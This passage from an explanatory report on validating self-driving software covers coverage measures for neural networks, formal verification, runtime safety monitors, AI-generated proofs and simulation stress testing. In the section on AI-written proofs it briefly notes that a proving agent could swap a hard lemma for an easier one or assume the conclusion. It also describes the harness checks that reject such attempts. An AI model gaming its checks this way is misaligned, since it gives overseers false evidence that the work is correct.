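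Checking tests against the requirements is difficult too. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) argue that a learned system's training data are its de facto requirements, and ask how anyone would know that those data are complete.

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. A neuron is a unit in the network that combines its inputs into one number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The single inputs that ran all the code activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

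The program DeepXplore altered images to activate unused neurons and to make similar networks disagree, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left around a bend, but steered right into the guardrail when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly. The results are impressive, but DeepXplore was designed to find disagreements as well as increase coverage, so they don't show that increasing coverage exposed the errors.

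Neuron coverage also has the same weakness as testing one parameter at a time. To explain why ordinary tests miss errors, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together. But an ordinary face would activate the "nose" neuron in one test, and a red car would activate the "red" neuron in another. Neuron coverage would then count both neurons as covered, even though nobody had tested the network on a clown.

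Neuron coverage can also be too easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 percent of the neurons, and reports finding further errors after coverage was complete.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard methods of fooling networks so that the altered images would also activate more neurons. They then generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steered cars. Higher neuron coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 results, and correlated with finding fewer in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

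"Defect" here meant a successful attempt to fool the network, which is only one kind of error. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to find faults. A test set of only strange cases might find many faults while covering little of ordinary driving. This is a fair defense of using coverage to record what engineers have tried, but not of generating tests to raise neuron coverage, which assumes that higher coverage will expose more errors.

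### Newer measures for neural networks

Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 attempt to improve the measure, is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that NLC can fall when engineers add tests. If a neuron's outputs are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set produces more distinct outputs. NLC also has no maximum, so engineers can't use it to tell when they have finished testing.

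Results for language models are similar. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with random noise. The coverage measures were better at tracking diversity, correctly tracking one kind in 26 of 33 setups and another in 30. They can therefore help show when a test set is repetitive, though computing them for a large model takes a lot of computation.

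*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and still listed the connection between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Some alternatives to structural coverage compare each test input with the training data. Surprise coverage, for example, is based on how much the network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training examples. A test set has good surprise coverage if its inputs cover a wide range of these differences.

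Input domain coverage is another alternative, and it does not use the network being tested. A separate model compresses each input into a few features, and the measure counts the combinations of those features that the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. It resembles the table of driving scenarios, except that a model determines the parameters.

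Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each traffic scene as a graph of vehicles and the relations between them, such as one following another or approaching from the opposite direction. Unlike a fixed table of parameters, a graph can represent any number of vehicles. Software can check the graphs against a list of standard patterns and report which ones are missing. It can also group similar scenes without a list, which makes unusual ones easier to spot. They tried the method on real and simulated traffic to measure coverage, so their results don't show how well it predicts failures.

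### Who writes the list

The main objection to coverage is that it only measures testing against a list somebody wrote. Cruise could have tested its software with buses in every kind of weather, traffic and junction, and reported full coverage, without ever using a bus longer than 40 feet. Hollander gives the example of a delivery robot that stopped and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous while doing nothing. He says such gaps in a specification are obvious once discovered but impossible to list in advance. The heavy tail of rare driving situations strengthens this objection, because people are least likely to think of the rarest ones.

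People can inspect a written list of tests and add to it. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* links each test scenario to the malfunctions it checks for, so an auditor can trace what the developer tested and why. An auditor from a city with longer buses might notice that the list has no entry for bus length, an omission that would be hard to see in a total of 100 million miles. Hollander advises developers to generalize each failure they find. From the blocked sidewalk, a developer could create tests for other places where stopping is dangerous and run them on every later version.

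Extending the list lowers the coverage figure, however. Suppose a developer has tested all 32,768 combinations and then adds bus length, with one bin for 40 feet or less and another for anything longer. The number of combinations doubles, so coverage falls from 100 percent to 50, even though the cars are no less safe than before. A regulator who sets a coverage target would give companies a reason to keep their lists short, so the regulator needs to examine the lists as well.

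## Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The proof covers every case the model allows, including those nobody thought to put in a test suite.

### What a proof establishes

Trying to prove the program correct would catch the typing error that made a car brake for obstacles within 20 meters instead of 30. The proof would fail because it has to show that the car brakes at every distance up to 30 meters, and the car doesn't brake at 25. Many verification tools also report a distance at which the program fails.

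*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the general problem. Given a set X of possible inputs, a function f that maps each input to an output, and a property ψ that the output should have, a verification tool must show that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, the tool searches for an x that violates the property. Showing that no such x exists proves the property.

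A car can crash even if its software has a valid proof of safety. The model may leave out something about the real car, such as how its tires slide on ice. The specification may be wrong, so a dangerous program can satisfy it. Or an assumption may be false, because the processor has a defect or the driver ahead brakes harder than the proof allows for. Rechecking the proof won't reveal these problems.

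### The seL4 kernel

The best evidence for formal verification comes from ordinary software. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a kernel, the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed version that a computer could run, and the final program in 8,700 lines of C. They then proved that the C program does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the specification allows. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirmed the result.

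The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and no program running on top of it can break it with malformed requests. This assumes that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the team has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

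Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it correct took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries. The other 11 went into a proof that covers 7,500 lines of C, by Trustworthy Systems' count, or roughly 700 lines per person-year. Self-driving vehicles contain hundreds of millions of lines of software, according to *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021). At the seL4 rate, verifying even 100 million lines would take nearly 150,000 person-years, so engineers could hope to verify only small, critical parts of a car's software.

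Early use of the kernel, in student projects and an effort to adapt it to another processor, turned up 16 defects in the C code. Verification turned up another 144. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, also lists about 150 bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification. A proof attempt can therefore expose some bad specifications, such as one that contradicts itself, but not one that is consistent and describes the wrong behavior. Klein and colleagues concede the cynic's point that their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and easier to reason about.

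### Where verified software still fails

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its translation preserves what a program does. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested it and ten other C compilers with a tool that writes random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They found 325 bugs in total, with at least one in every compiler.

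In the other compilers, many of the bugs were in the stages that rewrite a program to make it faster. CompCert's developers had verified those stages, and the researchers found no bugs there in about six years of processor time. They did find six bugs in the unverified part of CompCert that reads the source code. One of them made the compiled program treat a true comparison as false.

Two more bugs came from the model of the processor. One of the processor's instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted that limit, so CompCert sometimes produced numbers that were too large. The proof was valid for the processor in the model, which differed from the real one. The next tool in the chain rejected the bad instructions, so they did no harm.

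A more recent test had a similar result. Ten AI agents used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, to write a version of the widely used compression library zlib and prove that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had another AI agent attack the library by running the code 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

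However, it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads archive files. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file could trigger either fault. The theorem about compression was true, but it didn't cover a file falsely marked as containing several exabytes of data.

Verification was very effective in all these projects, and the remaining faults were in the parts it didn't cover. This is encouraging for a kernel, where the proof can cover most of the code. A self-driving car also has to interpret sensor data, which is much harder to verify formally.

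### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to prove something useful about driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a safety argument that would not require billions of test miles after every change to the planning software. Their model turns rules such as "don't hit someone from behind" and "don't cut in recklessly" into mathematics.

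For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's. The rear car's reaction time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After reacting, it brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max.

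The formula describes the worst case the assumptions allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes as gently as the rule permits. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is the rear car's braking distance from the higher speed it has reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

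Suppose both cars are driving at 20 meters per second, or about 45 miles an hour. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 meters before it reacts and 55.125 meters while braking, and the front car stops in 25 meters. The safe distance is therefore 40.375 meters, though it depends heavily on the assumed reaction time, acceleration and braking rates.

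| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 meters |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 meters |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45 meters |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65 meters |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 73 meters |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these numbers, because they involve a trade-off. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would make the proof apply to almost any driver ahead, but cars would have to leave such large gaps that traffic could not flow normally.

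### What the rule guarantees

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has to accelerate at no more than a during its reaction time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees that one of these happens before the rear car reaches the front one. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, for as long as the cars drive.

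*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. The paper also derived monitors from the formal model to measure how closely a simulated car's behavior matches the model.

With similar rules for sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, RSS offers two guarantees. If everyone on the road follows the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions. If only one car follows them, it can still be in a collision but never causes one. For example, a car with traffic on all sides can't stop its neighbors from swerving into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. Under RSS, the driver who failed to respond properly is to blame for a collision.

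This guarantee is useful to a developer or a court, but it differs from a low crash rate. Passengers can die in a crash that is entirely another driver's fault, and a car that breaks the rules might rarely hit anything because other drivers keep out of its way.

The guarantee also fails when one of its assumptions is false. Suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at 3 m/s² instead of 4. If it is following at the 40-meter distance and the worst case happens, it will hit the front car at 10.5 meters per second, or about 23 miles an hour. A developer can lower b_min in the rain, but then the car has to detect how slippery the road is.

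The most serious gap is perception, because the formula takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If the software hasn't detected an obstacle, it has no distance to check, and the car can follow the rule while driving into the obstacle. A wrong measurement causes a similar problem. If a bus is 20 feet longer than the software assumes, as in the Cruise crash, the real distance to it is 20 feet shorter than the one the car checks.

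Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors statistically, with redundant systems that detect objects independently. Suppose two systems each miss something dangerous in one hour out of 32,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could check each system's rate with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, whereas testing the combination directly would take billions. But this shortcut works only if the misses are independent, and heavy rain might blind both systems at once.

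### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks directly. The property they usually prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a given image and for every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount. To prove this, a tool calculates bounds on the network's outputs over all of these images. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the network gives the right answer for all of them.

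The difficulty is getting the bounds tight enough. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. A network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, so it must lie between −2 and 2. But a tool that tracks only the range of each number computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. If the specification requires an output below 3, the tool can't prove that the network meets it, even though it does.

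Better tools track how the numbers depend on each other, or split the region into pieces and calculate bounds for each. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. For a common type of network, verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

An annual competition shows the progress of verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmarks that range from tiny controllers to large image classifiers.

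| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. But the largest network was the same size as the year before. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on that year's largest network that changed anything from a single pixel to every pixel.

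The parameter counts also make the achievement sound more relevant to driving than it is, because the regions are so small. One benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimeter. In another, each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image can change by one step on a scale of 255. That region contains up to 3^3072 images, a number with 1,466 digits, which is too many to test individually, but they would all look the same to a person.

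Even small regions can be too hard to verify. One network in the 2026 report classified 85 percent of its test images correctly, but the leading tool could prove that the answer was correct and robust to changes of two steps per number for only 60 percent of the images. It ran out of time on another 14 percent, after 1,000 seconds each. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

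### Why "pedestrian" has no specification

The bigger problem, which a faster tool would not solve, is that nobody can write down what a perception network should do. The safe-distance rule is easy to specify because it concerns distances and speeds. To specify a pedestrian detector, an engineer would have to define, in pixel values, exactly which images contain a pedestrian. The definition would have to include someone in a wheelchair, someone half hidden behind a van and someone carrying a mattress, but exclude a picture of a person on the side of a bus. Developers use neural networks because they don't know how to write such a definition.

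Local robustness avoids the problem by using the network's answer on one labeled image as the standard for slightly altered versions of that image. A proof of it can show that camera noise won't make the network miss a particular pedestrian, but not that the network will recognize her after she turns around, because that change is far larger than the alterations the proof covers.

Another approach in the competition uses a second network to supply the missing definition. Cai and colleagues trained this network, an image generator, to draw a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the rest of the scene. A tool then tries to prove that the network being verified, which estimates distance from the image, gives an answer close to the chosen distance. This property is much more meaningful than robustness to noise, and it involves only five inputs. But the proof covers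 only pictures the generator can draw, so it doesn't apply to a trailer without lights if the generator never draws one.

Proving that a whole self-driving system never fails is also far beyond current computing methods. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) describes the computation as impossibly intense. Fremont and colleagues think that engineers will have to verify components separately. Each component would have a contract stating what it may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee if those assumptions hold. A planner's contract might let it assume that perception reports every pedestrian within 60 meters. Someone would still have to show that perception does so, and without a specification, the argument has to be statistical.

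### A simple monitor for a complicated planner

A common compromise is to leave the learned planner unverified and add a simple program that can override it. Fremont and colleagues describe one version, the Simplex method. When a monitor detects that the car is about to enter an unsafe condition, it switches control to a fallback, such as a program that brakes or pulls over. Waymo's onboard validation layer has a similar purpose.

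This makes the proof much easier, because it doesn't have to cover the neural network. It only has to show that the monitor always switches to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the car safe. In the example above, the monitor has to act when the gap falls to 40 meters. If it waits until 30, the car will crash in the worst case even though the monitor and the brakes both work. With the right threshold, the fallback keeps the car safe whatever mistake the planner makes about following distance, including one that nobody has ever seen. The monitor can therefore prevent failures from the heavy tail even if nobody has found the faults that cause them.

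But the monitor needs data about what is around the car. If this data comes from the same perception software the planner uses, both will miss any object the software misses. A monitor with its own sensors works better. For example, a simple check on the raw laser readings might have stopped the Cruise car before it hit the bus. But the same check would also brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag, and sudden braking can itself be dangerous. Fremont and colleagues call keeping the false alarm rate low one of the main challenges in building monitors.

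The fallback also has to be safe. Stopping is usually a good choice on a city street, but not on a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane. Some systems ask a person for help instead, but the person can be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

Finally, a monitor enforces only the rules written for it. A following-distance monitor would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, since a car can enter one without getting too close to anything. Engineers could add a rule against crossing a line of cones, but the monitor would then have to allow for police officers directing traffic. Recognizing officers and understanding their gestures probably takes a neural network. Additions like these make the monitor more useful but harder to verify.

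### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proofs took so much work that it made sense to verify only small programs. AI has greatly reduced that work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a framework for verifying programs that do several things at once. One of the harder lemmas can take an expert hours or days. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proved all 4,257 lemmas without help, as well as 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard libraries. Earlier AI systems had proved 12 to 48 percent of the theorems they attempted, most of which were easier.

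The agent wrote a proof and a proof assistant checked it. If the check failed, the agent read the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. The surrounding software rejected any attempt that left a step unproved, altered the lemma or assumed the conclusion as an axiom. These checks are essential because the agent could otherwise replace a difficult statement with an easier one. Iris's existing proofs are public, so the model may have seen some in training, but it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the Lean version of Iris.

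Small models have improved too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that proved 52 percent of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project. The best previous result, on a different selection of seL4 theorems, was 27 percent.

Companies are applying these methods to software in use. Microsoft is verifying a Rust version of SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, as its engineers write and optimize it. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," said Son Ho, who works on the project, according to Lean (2026). When a system changes often, a developer who relies on test miles loses some of the evidence with every update. With proofs, the developer can have an AI repair them and check the new version before releasing it.

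### Whether cheap proofs help with specifications

In all this work on lemmas, someone had already stated what to prove. de Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that as proofs become easier to produce, the work will shift to defining precisely what "correct" means. He is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in its success, but the figures from the seL4 kernel support his argument. Its abstract specification took one person about four months, less than 2 percent of the effort that went into the proof. Automating proofs therefore removes nearly all the work of verifying a kernel, but very little of the work for a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a specification for it.

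AI can produce specifications automatically when there is an original to match. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and proving the translations correct. AI models completed 97 percent of them without help. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 years. A program could generate the specifications because each translation only had to match its original. Driving has no such original. The nearest equivalent is a human driver, but a specification copied from one would include the mistakes that a superhuman driver is supposed to avoid.

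AI agents can also write specifications from scratch. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents studied three existing programs, decided what each should do, and proved more than 1,200 theorems about them. They found real bugs in a drone autopilot. An agent can guess a program's purpose from its code and documentation, which is often enough to notice that two parts are inconsistent. But if the programmers were wrong about what is safe and the documentation repeats their mistake, the agent may well adopt it too.

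Proofs that take little effort could be more useful for finding conflicts between existing rules, such as the two behind Waymo's school-bus failure. If engineers wrote a car's rules formally, a tool could search every pair for situations in which the car can't obey both. It could repeat the search whenever someone changed a rule, to find new conflicts before any car met them on the road.

People would still have to decide which rule takes priority. Fremont and colleagues mention rulebooks, which arrange a car's objectives in a hierarchy, as one way to record those decisions. A proof could then show that the planning rules always give priority to the stopped school bus if the perception software has recognized it.

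## Stress testing in simulation

Developers have to test what they can't prove, such as whether the perception software recognizes a stopped school bus. Stress testing means creating hard conditions to find failures sooner than ordinary use would. Developers do most of it in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody.

A fleet on the road meets hard situations only as often as they occur in traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 trips, and the car crashes in one of every 100 dangerous cut-ins. The fleet will then crash this way about once in a million trips. A simulator that runs only dangerous cut-ins will expose the fault after about 100 runs.

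### What to search for

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In each task, the tester controls what happens around the car and watches how it responds, without using its code or weights.

Corso told Stanford HAI that a tester can always find some pathological situation that makes a car crash in a city. Engineers learn little from such a crash if no car could have avoided it. For example, a car going 30 mph needs about 11 meters to stop even if it brakes hard with no delay, so it will always hit a simulated pedestrian who jumps out five meters ahead.

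Finding the most likely failure is more useful than finding just any failure, because passengers will probably meet it first. A regulator would also want the probability of failure. But of the nine available tools that Corso and his co-authors compared, only two did more than look for any failure.

### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate a crash probability is to simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. If the probability per run is p, the typical relative error after n runs is √((1 − p)/(pn)), which follows from the formula for a single run in *Safe Start* (2026). Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 percent therefore takes about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 would end in a crash.

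*DriveFuzz* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 150 seconds per simulated drive. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 475 years on one simulator, or 17 days on 10,000 of them. A large company could afford this, but it would have to repeat the runs for every software version. Testing for a one-in-a-billion failure would take a thousand times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

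Importance sampling can give an equally precise estimate with far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous events common in the simulator, then weights each result to undo the exaggeration. The estimate is

P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in failure,

where N is the number of runs, x is what happened in a run, p(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulator.

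In the example above, the tester could make dangerous cut-ins happen in half the runs instead of one in 10,000. Each run with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 20,000 runs, about 10,000 include a cut-in, and about 100 of those end in a crash. The weighted total is 100 × 0.0002, or 0.02 crashes in 20,000 runs, which is a rate of one crash per million runs. The error is about 10 percent, the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

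If the tester makes the wrong events more frequent, the method's estimates can nearly all be wrong, even though they are correct on average. Suppose the car has another fault that makes it crash once in a million trips without any cut-in, so the true rate is two in a million. Only about 10,000 runs have no cut-in, so there is a 99 percent chance that the fault never shows up and the tester reports half the true rate. If it does show up, that one crash has a weight of about 2, and the tester reports about 50 times the true rate.

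Corso and his co-authors describe ways to limit the damage, such as combining the result with an estimate from ordinary sampling. But these methods can't reveal a rare fault that neither kind of run triggers. When the tester chooses the right events, the efficiency gains are large in other fields too. For language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports an average gain of more than 800 times for events rarer than one in 10 million.

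### A crash rate for Autoware

In real traffic, many vehicles make decisions at every moment, so the tester needs an automatic way to choose which events to exaggerate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of ordinary traffic based on recordings of human drivers, then adds human mistakes, such as failing to notice a neighboring vehicle.

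At each moment, for every move that each nearby vehicle could make, their program multiplies the chance that a human driver would make the move by the chance that it would cause a crash. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the adversary. The program makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more common, while the other vehicles drive normally. The weight of the run is the product of the weights of all the moves.

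The program can't predict which moves the tested car will handle badly, so it estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver. This makes it less effective at exposing mistakes that people don't make.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, the same researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They estimated that it would crash once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The system failed eight of 14 tests of basic skills. When a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, it hit them in 79 percent of cases.

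A system that crashes this often hardly needs importance sampling, because ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a car as safe as Waymo's. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) demonstrated it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk. An agent controls the car's surroundings, including the pedestrians, and learns by trial and error to cause a collision.

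At each step, the agent's score changes by the logarithm of the probability of the event it caused, so strange behavior lowers the score much more than ordinary behavior does. If the run ends without a collision, the agent also gets a large penalty, at least 10,000 points in the crosswalk example in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019).

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely route to a crash gets the best score. For example, a crash that takes a single one-in-a-million move loses the agent 13.8 points. A crash that takes ten moves, each with a probability of one in ten, loses it 23 points, because the sequence has a probability of one in 10 billion. The agent will therefore learn to prefer the single move.

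*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that the search tends to settle on one failure and leave other possibilities unexplored. The developer can fix that failure and search again, but that is still repairing failures one at a time. Which failure counts as "most likely" also depends on the probabilities in the traffic model. If the model makes jaywalking too rare, the agent will avoid it.

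Lee also describes a version that looks for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. A developer can use it to catch regressions by searching for cases that the old software handled and the new software gets wrong.

### What searches have found

A fuzzer is a program that generates tests, alters them, keeps the alterations that bring the system closer to failure, and repeats. In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues used one to test Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Their fuzzer changed other vehicles' maneuvers to shrink the margin between the free road around the car and the distance the car needed to stop. When it found a near miss, it searched similar situations more thoroughly.

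In 20 hours it found 13 crash scenarios of five types. In the same time, random changes produced one safety violation and adaptive stress testing produced five. Even in 200 hours, the existing techniques found at most two of the types. Searching around near misses works on newer systems too. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) found 129 percent more failures this way than a random search did, and found them 2.5 times faster.

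DriveFuzz also varies the weather, the pedestrians and the slipperiness of the road, and it checks for broken traffic rules as well as crashes. In a week it found 34 bugs, of which 18 were in Autoware, 13 in another driving system and three in the simulator. In one Autoware bug, the perception software measured distances from the center of the car and the planner ignored the car's size, so the edge of the bumper hit obstacles during turns. Testing the perception software by itself might not have revealed this bug.

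Some failures occur only in a very narrow range of conditions, which random changes can easily miss. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculated the shortest distances at which a vehicle can merge or cross safely, and tested four open-source systems around those values. They found defects in 3,962 of 14,506 tests, or 27 percent, including crashes, software failures and broken traffic rules. They deliberately chose hard cases, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving.

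In one series, Apollo was waiting to merge from a standstill with plenty of clear road ahead. When an approaching car started 85 meters away, Apollo let it pass, and when it started 95 meters away, Apollo merged safely in front of it. When it started 90 meters away, Apollo waited until the car reached the merging point and then drove into its side.

This result is a problem for tests that assume similar cases have similar outcomes, because Apollo crashed in one case but passed others only five meters away on either side. Liu and his co-authors make that assumption when they certify that a car can handle cut-ins after it passes 36 cases.

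The most recent comparison, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), tested two systems that also run on university research vehicles. It used a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. A program learned to predict in which scenarios the two would agree, then ran those in the fast simulator and the rest in the detailed one. The table gives the average number of failures per search, all confirmed in the detailed simulator.

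| Situation | Search time | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Not all of these failures were crashes. In the pedestrian test, for example, getting too close while still moving also counted.

Many failures can come from a few faults, so for repair, finding different faults matters more than finding many failures. In the pedestrian test, another method predicted the results of some simulations instead of running them. It found 164 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone, but they covered only 11 percent of the kinds of failure, compared with 60 percent for the detailed simulator. When DriveFuzz used feedback about driving quality to guide its search, it found 19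 misbehaviors in six hours, compared with 10 without the feedback, but all 19 came from three bugs.

### Where simulators are least reliable

The simulated car may behave differently from the real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that wouldn't happen in reality, from false confidence, which occurs when a simulator is too easy and fails to expose real failures. DriveFuzz produced a false alarm when a car crashed into a building because the simulator hadn't properly applied the car's steering commands. False confidence is more serious than a false alarm because it can put a dangerous car on the road, rather than just waste engineers' time.

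Simulators that agree on ordinary driving may still disagree on failures. Sorokin and his co-authors found that a fast simulator and a detailed one gave the same result on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for the other, mostly because neither simulator reported a failure. Both reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios, and the fast simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found. The detailed simulator could differ from the road in the same way, and comparing two simulators can't rule that out.

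Simulators are also hardest to check where failures are rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million, so even a huge recording of traffic contains few crashes. Developers therefore have little data on what drivers do just before a crash to check a simulator against.

The traffic model also limits what a search can find. Liu and his co-authors simulated daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with a 30 mph limit, so their test couldn't find a fault that appears only at night or on a freeway. The developer must define what counts as a failure, too. A search that looked only for collisions would have missed all 11 of Waymo's closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026.

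### Checking the simulator against the road

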